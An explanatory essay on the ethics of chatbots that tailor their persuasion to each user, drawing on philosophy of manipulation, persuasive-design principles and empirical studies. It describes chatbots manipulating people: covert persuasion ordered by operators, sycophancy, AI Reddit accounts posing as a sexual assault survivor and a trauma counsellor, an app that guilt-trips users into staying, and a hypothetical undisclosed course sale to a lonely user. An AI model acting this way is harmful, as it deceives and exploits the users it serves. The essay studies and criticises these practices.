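# The ethics of persuasion by chatbots that adapt their wording to each user

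## Persuasion, manipulation and how a chatbot adapts its wording

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text so far. People ask them about symptoms, contracts and break-ups. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults reported using AI daily.

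A chatbot's answers can change what people believe and do. It writes for one reader and can change its approach after each reply, whereas a poster shows everyone the same slogan. Many chatbots also keep notes on the reader between conversations. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, see a new kind of risk because the system can adjust a manipulative strategy in real time, it can influence someone gradually over long use, and no human reviews most of the exchanges.

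The ethical question is when it is acceptable for a chatbot to influence users by adapting its wording to them. Adapting wording to a listener cannot be wrong in itself, since a good doctor does it with a frightened patient, but swindlers also do it to cheat people.

### Working definitions

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does without forcing them. What philosophers call rational persuasion does this by offering reasons and evidence that the other person can weigh. Coercion instead changes a person's options, using a threat or penalty to leave only one sensible choice. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that both are usually done openly, so the person affected knows what is happening.

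Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who wants a partner to clean the house and falsely says that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner then reasons well from a false premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists several open disputes about the term, including whether it is also deception to keep someone from learning something true.

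Manipulation is influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person. Deception is one form, but a speaker can also manipulate someone without saying anything false, by making them feel guilty or appealing to their fears at the right moment. Philosophers disagree about what exactly makes such influence wrong, and Susser and colleagues allow that a greater benefit can sometimes justify a manipulative act.

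Researchers do not use the words "persuasion" and "manipulation" consistently. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of work on persuasion and deception by language models, notes that some authors reserve "persuasion" for appeals to reason, while others use it to cover manipulation as well. The broader use suits chatbots better, because one message often mixes appeals to reason with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

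### Style, argument and what to raise

Tailoring means changing wording, arguments or emphasis to suit a particular user. The mildest kind changes the style but not the content. For example, a chatbot can use shorter sentences for a tired person and a warmer tone for an anxious one.

A chatbot can also choose the argument most likely to persuade each user. To recommend home insulation, it might talk about heating bills to a thrifty user and about the climate to one who worries about her grandchildren. Both arguments may be sound. The operator (the company or person that deploys the chatbot) could even keep a persuasion profile, which records the kinds of appeal that have worked on a user before.

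Finally, a chatbot can choose which topics to raise. Someone who asks about insomnia may hear about caffeine, a doctor or a product, and will not know what the answer left out. This choice can influence the user even if every sentence is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises this worry even about nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to choose by health when they would otherwise have chosen by taste. The choice of topics can also go wrong when there is no aim to persuade. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), an account of how Google's Gemini draws on personal data, describes a fault called "tunnel vision", in which a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them.

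### How information about the user reaches the model

A deployed model gets its information about a particular user from text that the chatbot's software assembles before each reply. The model's weights do not normally change during the conversation.

The operator's instructions usually come first, in a system prompt that the user does not see. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* treats system prompts as a safety tool, for instance to steer a chatbot away from flattering a user's harmful beliefs. Operators can also use them for other purposes. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), the researchers acted as the operator and instructed a chatbot to argue covertly against each user's position on universal basic income.

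A chatbot may also be given a profile based on what users say about themselves. Many services let users write standing instructions about themselves, and some ask questions at sign-up. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built detailed profiles for an experiment on relationship advice. Participants filled in a survey that took a median of 26 minutes. A second language model turned their answers into a short description, in which a score of four out of five became a phrase such as "often stays on task". The software then added this description to the system prompt.

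Memory also lets a chatbot use information from earlier conversations. For another group in the same experiment, a model summarised all previous sessions at the end of each day, and the next day's conversation began with that summary in the prompt. Commercial memory draws on more sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and warns that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. A user's emails and photos can far exceed what Google's model can take in at once. According to Venkatachary, the system therefore searches them for relevant items and puts only those into the model's working memory.

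A chatbot can also draw on the current conversation, which reveals more than the user intends. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes research in which models inferred location, age, income and sex from ordinary text. For example, mentioning a landmark can reveal the user's city. A model may also change its answer to fit the kind of person it infers the user to be. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) calls this implicit personalisation and links it to stereotypes about race, gender, income and age. A user can delete a saved memory but not an inference that the model draws afresh from her phrasing.

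Training on user ratings, by contrast, takes place before the conversation starts. Developers record which answers people prefer and adjust the model to produce more like them. This mostly fits the model to users in general. Because people often rate agreement highly, it can also teach sycophancy, the tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy. Developers can also train on the preferences of particular users. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues in which people preferred models tuned on user preference data to models that only received user information in the prompt. Developers can use conversations for later training too. OpenAI may use personal users' chats and remembered information to improve its models unless they turn that setting off.

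### Persuasion that nobody ordered

Sometimes an operator clearly intends its chatbot to influence users. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of the titles in an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had people choose a book. With a search engine that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of participants picked one, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote those titles.

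Chatbots may also persuade in ordinary answers, without such an instruction. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) set out to measure how often this happens. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on education, mental health, marketing and politics, and turned each into a one-sentence question. One was from someone who puts off sleep to prolong the quiet of the night. A language model then played the user in 15 different styles, such as venting, arguing and telling anecdotes. Five models played the chatbot, each with both a neutral prompt and an instruction to be persuasive, which produced 6,000 simulated conversations. One of those five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the chatbot's turns using a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

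Under the neutral prompt, 7,654 of 7,657 turns contained at least one technique. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 68.9% of turns, followed by framing (choosing the light in which to present a fact) at 34.3%. The mix depended heavily on the topic and much less on the user's style of reply. Encouragement, for example, appeared in 53.1% of mental health turns but only 19.6% of turns overall. Of 372 well-liked human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4% contained a technique, and the human writers relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony.

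The figure of nearly 100% is less alarming than it sounds, because the list counts logic and evidence as techniques, so almost any answer that gives a reason qualifies. The labelling was also rough. In a test, only 58% of the model's labels matched one from the human annotators. No real users took part, so the audit cannot show that anyone changed their mind, as Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge.

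Poungpeth and colleagues found that when models were instructed to persuade, they prompted users to reflect for themselves in only 3.7% of turns, a drop of 17.6 percentage points. The models also differed from one another without that instruction. Alibaba's Qwen3 offered more affirmation and positive emotion, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 offered more logic and evidence. The researchers attribute these differences to the developers' training choices.

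The definition of persuasion requires an intention, but *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* notes how hard it is to apply ideas such as belief and intent to AI systems. It is easier to look for the intention in the people who build or run the chatbot. An operator who tells it to "promote the course" plainly intends to persuade. A developer whose training happens to produce a reassuring chatbot may not, and then it is fair to ask whether the developer should have foreseen the effect and checked for it.

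### The sleep course

In a hypothetical case, a woman who sleeps badly asks a chatbot for help. In the first week, it gives her standard advice about light, caffeine and regular hours. In the second, she mentions that she has moved to a new city and is lonely in the evenings. In the third, she writes at two in the morning, worried about her job. The chatbot keeps all of this in its memory.

The operator sells a sleep course and has instructed the chatbot to suggest it where it fits. In the fourth week, after another bad night, the chatbot answers in the short, warm sentences she responds to. It tells her that the course could help her feel sharper at work and that it includes a weekly group where she would meet people with the same trouble. It does not mention free guides that teach much of the same material, or suggest that she see a doctor. Everything it tells her is true, and the course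 helps some of the people who finish it. The terms of service state that the company sells courses, but the chatbot does not tell her this before she buys the course that night.

That last message uses all three kinds of tailoring. How easily a chatbot could produce such a message depends partly on the memory settings. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health by default, so her insomnia would enter its memory only if she opted in. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information that users share.

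### How to read the evidence

Much of the evidence on cases like this comes from randomised trials. Researchers randomly assign people to two or more groups, treat the groups differently and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average at the start, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the treatment.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers report the difference in percentage points. In the book experiment, the rates were 61.2% and 22.4%, a difference of 38.8 percentage points, although the first is nearly three times the second.

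Studies usually measure opinions on a scale, but the scales differ, so researchers divide the change in opinion by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Many papers call the result Cohen's d. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives one effect as both 6.77 points and 0.25 SD, which implies an SD of about 27 points. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a shift of 0.36 SD from a single openly persuasive conversation and 0.034 SD from eight weeks of covert attempts. With an SD of 27 points, those shifts would be nearly ten points and less than one point. If answers follow a bell curve, the larger shift moves a person from the middle of the group to above about 64% of it, and the smaller to above about 51%.

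The smaller effect was still statistically significant, which means only that chance alone would rarely produce it, not that it was large. Comparing d between studies also takes some care, because not all studies divide by the same measure of spread. For their daily measures, Akbulut and colleagues divide by the variation left after their model accounts for lasting differences between participants. This is smaller than the full spread, so the same change gives a larger d.

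An effect size can measure how much the chatbot influenced the woman who bought the sleep course, but judging whether it should have influenced her requires a moral standard. There are four main candidates. The first, which grew out of design research on persuasive technology, is that persuasion is acceptable if it follows rules of honesty and disclosure. The second is that influence must work through the person's own reasoning. The third is that persuasion should be judged by whether people end up better informed and better off. The fourth is that we should judge the whole relationship between the user and the chatbot, rather than the message in the fourth week alone.

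## First view: persuasion is acceptable under design rules of honesty and disclosure

Designers had rules for persuasive computers long before computers could hold a conversation. The rules come from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. They allow a designer to try to change what users think or do, as long as the designer tells the truth, discloses the aim and takes responsibility for the results.

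### Fogg's three roles for a computer

B. J. Fogg, a researcher at Stanford University, named the subject "captology", from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies" (Fogg, 1997, *Captology*). In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) explained that persuasion requires intention. For example, a rainstorm may cause people to buy umbrellas, but it does not persuade them, because nobody meant it to.

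On this account, computers have no intentions of their own, so the intention behind a persuasive computer comes from people. It may come from the makers, such as the designers of a video game that teaches children healthy habits. It may come from whoever provides the device, such as a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he becomes tidier. Or it may come from the user, such as someone who buys a calorie counter to eat less. A chatbot can combine all three when a developer trains it to be encouraging, an operator instructs it to promote a product, and the user asks it to nag her about bedtime, which is the only one of these influences she has agreed to.

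Fogg also distinguished three roles a computer can play. As a tool, it makes something easier to do. His example was a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when someone exercises too hard or too gently. As a medium, it provides an experience. For example, visitors to a San Francisco museum could make imaginary choices about sex and see how each would affect their chance of catching HIV. As a social actor, it creates a relationship. In a CD-ROM for children, a character called HB urged them to eat more fruit and vegetables and praised them when they did.

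A chatbot is mainly a social actor. According to Fogg, people respond to a computer socially when it shows lifelike features such as emotion, plays a role such as coach or assistant, or follows social rules such as greeting, apologising and taking turns. *Advancing Typology of Computer-Supported Influence* (Stibe, 2015) lists five kinds of cue that prompt this response: physical cues, psychological cues, language, the dynamics of an exchange, and social roles. A text-only chatbot has no face or body to give physical cues, but it can supply the other four. It can also act as a tool when it works out a sleep schedule, or as a medium when it plays the interviewer in a practice job interview, but it does both by talking to the user.

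In an interview with Affective Design, Fogg said that most people would rather have a tool than a machine that makes small talk, and imagined how annoying it would be if a petrol pump asked how you are today. The popularity of chatbots suggests that he was wrong, or at least that people accept small talk when they also use conversation to complete a task.

Fogg's 1998 paper proposed judging the ethics of persuasion by asking who gains and who loses. When a slot machine uses animation and stories to keep people playing, the manufacturer and the casino gain while players lose time and money. Fogg thought no single code would fit every case, but he named some minimum values for designers, including avoiding deception and respecting privacy. The next year, two researchers from Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab went further.

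### Motivations, methods and outcomes

In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999) begin with the case of one person persuading another. They judge the act by the persuader's motivations, the methods used and the outcomes, intended or not.

People with the same intent can have different motives. Suppose three people all intend to get a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. One wants the stranger to live better, one wants revenue for the family farm, and one secretly hopes the stranger will eat a bad piece of fruit and fall ill. The first motive is admirable, unlike the last. The farmer's motive is closer to neutral, so whether the farmer acts ethically depends more on the methods and the outcome. Even someone with a good motive may act wrongly by playing on exaggerated fears to get the stranger to eat fruit.

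The persuader is responsible for outcomes he could reasonably have predicted. If the stranger dies of an allergy to kumquats, the persuader is to blame only if the allergy is common. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander apply the same test to designers, who deserve praise for good outcomes they intended and are at fault only for bad outcomes they intended or could reasonably have predicted.

Persuasive technology stands between the persuader and the person being persuaded. Unlike a billboard, which only carries a message, what the paper calls an active persuasive technology responds to the person in front of it. The machine is never to blame, because it cannot form intentions or make choices. If a slot machine entices someone to gamble away his savings, the responsibility lies with its creators, the casino that bought it and the gambler. Programmers bear more responsibility than an artist who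 paints a billboard, because what they build does the persuading.

A chatbot's creators are often two companies, a developer and an operator. Each can blame the other, since the operator ordered the sales pitch but the developer's model generated the wording. The 1999 framework has no formula for dividing the blame, but its test of what each party could have predicted is a reasonable place to start.

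Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander draw eight principles from the framework. They defend the principles mostly by arguing that people do better overall when designers always follow them, but suggest that readers might also treat violations as risk factors. In that case, the more principles a design violates, the more likely it is to be unethical. A single violation calls for closer scrutiny but does not prove that the design is unethical.

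### The eight principles applied to chatbots

The principle on outcomes forbids designers to aim for any outcome that would be unethical if it came about without the technology, or without any persuasion. This is harder to apply when the persuasion differs from user to user. A leaflet has one intended outcome, but a chatbot that tailors its language may steer each user toward a slightly different one. Selling a sleep course to someone with ordinary insomnia does no harm, but selling it to a man whose breathing stops in the night and who needs a doctor may do a good deal of harm. An operator who tells the chatbot to suggest the course where it fits has left that distinction to the model. Whether an outcome is acceptable can also depend on culture. The 1999 paper mentions a doll meant to discourage teenage pregnancy, which Americans might welcome and a society that values early marriage might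 not, and one chatbot can talk to people from both societies.

Designers must also have motives that would be acceptable in traditional persuasion. This rule works well for an operator, whose reasons are usually plain. It does not help with persuasion that nobody intended. If a model has learned from user ratings to reassure people, for example, there may be no motive behind the habit to examine.

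The principle on predictable consequences covers that case, because it requires creators to "consider, contend with, and assume responsibility for all reasonably predictable outcomes". One example is a computerised baby that schools lend to teenagers to show them how hard parenthood is. The baby might cry all night before a college entrance exam, or a student might enjoy it and want a real one. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander expect designers to find such problems through user testing and address them, perhaps with an emergency off switch or supervision by a teacher.

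This applies directly to chatbots, although nobody can predict a chatbot's exact sentences. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, explain that a chatbot's output depends on probability, so designers cannot control it directly as they could with older rule-based programs. They can only steer it through the chatbot's training and the text they give it. A developer can still run thousands of trial conversations and count how often the chatbot flatters a user or pushes a product on someone in distress. If that happens in one trial in fifty, the company should expect it to happen to customers. However, short trials will not reveal harms that build up over months. A company that tests only single conversations relies on a single-session assumption, a premise that may hold for one conversation but fail over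 many.

One of the two privacy principles requires creators to respect users' privacy at least as much as their own. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander described this kind of tailoring in 1999, imagining a computer game that reads a player's medical records, finds an iron deficiency and rewrites its plot so that the hero is a spinach character with an iron sword. A chatbot may not need the medical records, because users tell it about their health or reveal it in their phrasing. The standard is rather weak because, as Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander admit in a footnote, some designers care little about their own privacy. A designer who knows how to switch off a chatbot's memory is also in a different position from a user who has never opened the settings.

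The other privacy principle requires close scrutiny of any technology that passes personal information to a third party. Such a technology is called a "big brother", and an example is a bathroom sink that tells a restaurant owner which employees washed their hands. A "little sister" deals only with the user, like a sink that scolds a child for leaving the tap running. A chatbot's conversations pass through a company's servers, and sometimes through those of a second company that supplies the model. So although the chatbot speaks only to the user, it may have less in common with a little sister than with My Secret Pal, a deliberately sinister design that the two researchers collected from students. My Secret Pal is a doll that tells children its secrets so that they tell theirs, which parents can later search. The principle does not cover a company that collects personal details to help a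 user and then uses them itself to sell her something, since no third party is involved.

Under the disclosure principle, creators should reveal why they want to persuade, how they do it and what result they are after, except where openness would badly weaken the pursuit of "an otherwise ethical goal". An operator can easily state its motive and aim, but its methods are harder to disclose. *Are Persuasive Technologies Really Able to Communicate?* describes the older assumption that the engineer or designer speaks to the user through the machine. A designer who wrote every message could list the techniques in them, but a chatbot's messages are generated by a model. The operator can publish its system prompt, but the prompt might contain only an instruction to recommend the course, and the model might add the appeal to loneliness by itself. Vonschallen and colleagues add that a model's apparent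 personality can shift during a conversation.

An operator can still disclose what information the chatbot stores about the user and whether there is a persuasion profile, which the operator would know because it would have set one up. It can also report test results, such as how often the chatbot used emotional appeals when recommending a product. These results would describe the chatbot's usual behaviour, but not what it did in the message the user is reading.

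The accuracy principle prohibits misinforming people to persuade them. In the 1999 example, a bathroom scale shows a teenage girl a weight lower than her real one, to protect her from an eating disorder. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander object even though the motive is kind. If she finds out, she may stop trusting persuasive technology altogether. People also have no instinct for catching a machine in a lie, though they can sometimes spot a human liar by a shaking voice or a sweaty face.

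This principle also applies directly to chatbots. A chatbot that invents a clinical trial to sell a supplement breaks it. If the model gets a fact wrong and nobody intended to mislead, the operator may be excused because the principle includes the words "in order to". But developers know that their models make such mistakes, so the principle on predictable consequences applies.

Omissions are harder to deal with than false statements. The paper says that people wonder what a car dealer is leaving out and check elsewhere, but its principle mentions only misinformation. Tailoring makes a one-sided selection of facts harder to catch, because a chatbot's answer may have only one reader, whereas thousands of people see the same advertisement and a rival or a journalist can point out what is missing.

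The last of the eight is a golden rule that creators should never try to persuade people of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. The rule works best when designer and user are alike. A designer who loves his job might happily let a chatbot talk him into working in the evenings, while a user who went part-time to see more of her children would hate it. The designer may also be less vulnerable than the user. A designer who sleeps well can consent to a sales pitch for a sleep course because he would ignore it.

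Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander discuss a different difficulty. A father who smokes a pack a day designs something to persuade his teenage son to stop smoking, although he would not accept such persuasion himself. This violates the rule, but they do not think it necessarily makes him an unethical designer.

They support the rule with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be in society. This makes the rule stricter than its wording, because the engineer has to allow for the chance that he is the user lying awake and short of money. A company that builds a chatbot for millions of strangers should apply this stricter version, though it would still have to find out what those strangers value.

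The 1999 paper says that ethical scrutiny must centre on methods, but none of its eight principles names a method that is unfair in itself. An open and truthful appeal to guilt can comply with the rules on privacy, disclosure and accuracy. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) classifies manipulative designs in current products. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes one case from their research, a companion app called Cute AI that begs users not to leave and offers the options "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The app's aim is obvious, and the buttons hardly misinform anyone. The golden rule might forbid this design, but as worded it concerns what people are persuaded of, not how they are persuaded.

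### The persuasive systems design model

*Persuasive Systems Design* (Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa, 2009) aimed to give software teams a model they could build from. The model takes many of its features from Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology*, which expanded his earlier ideas, but the paper criticises the book for not explaining how to turn its principles into software requirements. The model became a standard reference, and Scopus lists 1,517 citations. The paper defines persuasive systems as ones that change, shape or reinforce attitudes or behaviour "without using coercion or deception".

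A team that uses the model starts from seven assumptions. One is that information technology is never neutral, because it always influences people. Another is that persuasion often works in small steps, as when an app first suggests some vegetables with dinner and later suggests half a plate of them. The team must make the overall goal clear at every step. Persuasion should "always be open", even when it serves a good cause.

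Next, the team works out who intends to persuade whom, what the user wants and what situation she is in. It also chooses between a direct and an indirect route to persuasion. The direct route is to give arguments to people who are able and willing to weigh them, and its effects tend to last longer. The indirect route is to use mental shortcuts, such as trust in an expert, and it suits people who are in a hurry or not very interested.

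Finally, the team chooses from 28 features that help with the task, keep up the dialogue, make the system credible or involve other people. The researchers' worked example is Nike+, which linked a sensor in a running shoe to a website. It suggested training plans, congratulated runners who met their goals, mentioned the elite trainers behind the plans and let teams compete. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites a finding that people stick with online health programmes better when the programmes use more of these features.

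Seven features work largely through language, and a chatbot could use all of them in a single reply. Two change meaning slightly when applied to chatbots. In the 2009 model, "tailoring" means fitting information to a group, such as beginners, and a separate feature called personalisation covers the individual. "Liking" originally referred to attractive visual design, but in chat it would come mostly from the chatbot's manner.

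| Feature | Example in chat | Ethical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | A user worried about her job reads that better sleep improves concentration. | The chatbot picks the worry that sells best and skips facts that matter more to her. |
| Praise | "You kept to your bedtime all week. Well done." | Praise slides into flattery, and she stops hearing when something is going wrong. |
| Suggestion | "Would you like to join the course tonight?" | The offer comes when she is too tired to think it over. |
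| Similarity | The chatbot picks up her slang and short sentences. | She trusts it as someone like her, though it has never had a bad night. |
| Liking | It is warm and a little funny. | She finds it awkward to doubt or refuse something she has grown fond of. |
| Social role | It introduces itself as her sleep coach. | She expects a coach's loyalty from software that works for a seller. |
| Authority | "Sleep specialists recommend this method." | She takes support for a general method as support for this product, or the specialists do not exist. |

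None of these features is wrong in itself. A nurse might use most of them in a single visit. But Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa rejected two techniques that Fogg had included: surveillance, because people often cannot choose whether to be observed, and conditioning (training behaviour through rewards and punishments), because it is often not done openly.

Chatbots can also put some of the model's sensible advice to worse uses. The researchers advise designers to look for opportune moments and to avoid, for example, reminding someone to take her pills while she is giving a presentation. A chatbot that remembers a user's bad nights could work out when she is easiest to persuade, which may help the seller at her expense. The social features present a similar problem. In the 2009 examples, users draw encouragement from other people, for instance through a shared fitness journal. *When AI Gets Persuaded,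 Humans Follow* replaces the human companion with an AI agent, so people conform to a machine. If they mistook the agent for a person, the system would have deceived them, which the model forbids.

Some researchers now want a stricter check on which features are chosen. Tikka, Tiitinen and colleagues (2025) combine the model with self-determination theory, which holds that people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and connection to others. A team would then ask both whether a feature works and whether users still act on their own motives.

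### Keeping quiet for a good cause

The 1999 principles allow secrecy when openness would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal, but the 2009 model does not. Oinas-Kukkonen later repeated in *Behavior Change Support Systems* that persuasion should always be transparent.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander allowed the exception because people who notice a persuasive technique may resist it, so disclosure could spoil persuasion that would have done them good. The evidence on chatbots supports this premise but makes the exception look dangerously wide. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions cut its effect on policy views roughly in half. If losing half the effect counts as significant, nearly any persuader can claim the exception, and the persuader also decides whether the goal is ethical.

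Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on real users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, AI accounts wrote 1,783 comments there without the users' knowledge, The Decoder reported. Some accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

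The researchers argued that their findings would help people understand AI manipulation and defend against it. Critics objected that nobody on the forum had consented. The university stood by its approval of the study but said that the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A spokesperson told 404 Media that the university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its advice was not binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The team then decided not to publish.

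The exception, as worded, could excuse the secrecy, because learning how AI persuades people is a respectable goal and a warning on every comment would have spoiled the experiment. But it does not excuse the invented survivor or counsellor, because those were falsehoods used to persuade, and the accuracy principle has no exception. A bot that argued honestly but did not disclose that it was a bot would be a harder case. Many forum members would probably still have objected, but the 1999 rules would have given them much less basis for it.

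Defenders of the exception can reply that the other seven principles still apply and that anyone who relies on the exception should expect closer scrutiny. They can also distinguish between hiding a technique and hiding the persuasion itself. A teenager who takes home the computerised baby knows that it is a lesson about parenthood, even if the teacher does not explain when it will cry. Similarly, a smoker who asks a chatbot to use whatever encouragement works, without explaining each attempt, has agreed to the secrecy in advance. Strict openness could also leave some people worse off, for example if disclosure halved the effect of a chatbot that reminds them to take their blood-pressure pills.

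The reply supports a narrow exception. A chatbot may leave a technique unexplained if the user knows that it is trying to persuade her, knows who wants her persuaded and why, and has agreed to that. The reply does not support hiding a commercial interest, because the operator would then be judging its own case, and the 2009 rule is safer. A chatbot with no order to conceal its aim might also lose less by being open than the experiment implies. The instructions that participants saw included such an order, which probably put some of them off.

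### The sleep course under these rules

The woman who bought the sleep course received a message that was true in every sentence. The company was motivated by revenue, like a farmer who wants people to eat more vegetables, and selling a course that helps some people is an acceptable aim. Nothing described so far breaks the design rules.

The sale fails the disclosure rule because the chatbot recommended the course without telling the user that its operator earned money from it. The 1999 paper raises a similar worry about home finance software whose makers have arranged to promote certain companies' shares. The operator might answer that its terms of service mention the courses, and the 1999 principles do not specify where disclosure has to appear. That answer fails under the 2009 model, which requires that users be able to see the overall goal at every step. She received three weeks of ordinary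 advice before the offer, with no sign that a sale might follow.

The exception for good causes does not apply either. The ethical goal here is better sleep, and the course would work just as well if she knew who was selling it. Disclosure might lose the company a sale, but making a sale is not the kind of goal the exception covers.

The operator could also have predicted that someone tired and lonely might buy on impulse, or take the course and put off seeing a doctor. Under the principle on predictable consequences, it should have tested for both and given the chatbot instructions for handling them. The operator also used what she had said about her evenings and her job to sell to her, although she had mentioned these things to get help, and few of its own staff would want that done to them.

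On this view, the sale was wrong, but a few changes would make it acceptable. The chatbot would have to say that its operator sells the course, mention the free guides, and suggest seeing a doctor if the insomnia continues. It could keep the rest of the message, including the warm, short sentences, and still send it after the user's bad night.

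## Second view: influence must work through the person's own reasoning

Under the design rules, the operator could disclose everything and still send its offer after a bad night, when the user is tired and lonely. Many philosophers would object to the timing itself, because they hold that influence on a person's beliefs or choices is acceptable only if it works through her own reasoning.

Reasoning here can involve emotion. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that good deliberation takes relevant emotions into account, so a chatbot may mention a user's loneliness if it bears on her decision. Philosophers who share this general view disagree about what a manipulator does wrong.

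### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. The manipulator usually exploits a weakness, such as a bias or a strong emotion.

One example compares two groups of friends. The first parade martinis in front of a man who loves them but ought not to drink, and he gives in. The second know that he plans an evening of drinking and worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He stays sober and never learns of the plan. On this view, only the second group manipulated him, even though he made the better choice, because he didn't know about their plan and so couldn't weigh it in his decision. The first group tempted him openly, so he could take the temptation into account.

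The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define, since nobody can list every psychological mechanism behind an influence. Susser and colleagues reply that people only need to be able to rely on their ordinary assumptions. A smoker who sees a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet assumes that health officials want to discourage him from smoking. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the photographs to drive smokers to drink, the influence would be hidden even though the picture is plainly visible. A user who takes a sales pitch for neutral advice is in much the same position.

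It is often impossible to prove that a hidden influence changed a particular person's decision. Susser and colleagues therefore judge a strategy by whether a reasonable person should expect it to manipulate people. Their clearest example comes from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt stressed or useless. Facebook denied that the tools described in the document were for targeting advertisements. If anyone did use them that way, Susser and colleagues have no doubt that it was manipulation.

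### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

The philosopher Robert Noggle looks at the state of mind that the influence produces. As Susser and colleagues summarise his theory, beliefs should be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator pushes one of these away from its ideal. In *Manipulation*, Noggle calls his theory the Mistake Account because he thinks all ordinary manipulation works by introducing a mistake. The theory covers nagging and emotional blackmail, which are hard for the victim to miss.

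Philosophers disagree about whose ideals count. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer. In its early version, a manipulator leads another person away from what the manipulator believes are the ideals. The philosopher Anne Barnhill objects and measures the influence against the other person's real interests. In one of her examples, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Barnhill thinks he has manipulated her, but on Noggle's early version he has not, because he sincerely believes that she ought to feel guilty.

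The difference matters for chatbots because companies often believe in their products. An operator that honestly overrates its sleep course could frighten users into buying it and still pass a test based on the operator's own beliefs. It would fail Barnhill's version, but applying that version requires someone to decide what the user's real interests are.

### Indifference to reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he uses the case of Janice and a nastier one about two colleagues competing for a promotion. One is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he does not hide that he wants her to relapse. He gets the promotion after she relapses.

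Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation. They hold that if she could not resist, he coerced her, and if she could, she acted for a bad reason. This is consistent, but it seems a poor description of what he did, because he neither threatened her nor offered her anything she had reason to take.

On Klenk's account, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see the reasons for what she is being led to think or do. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false, a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Klenk first called the manipulator's fault carelessness. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he changed the word to "indifference" because "carelessness" made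 people think of lazy manipulators, when many are painstaking.

This account suits chatbots well because it concerns how someone selected the message. An operator that tests a hundred versions of an offer and keeps the one that sells most has chosen by effect alone. An operator that uses a persuasion profile does the same unless it also checks that the appeals give good reasons. But Klenk's test may count too much as manipulation. A nurse who tells a joke to calm a patient before an injection also picks it for its effect, and few people would call her a manipulator.

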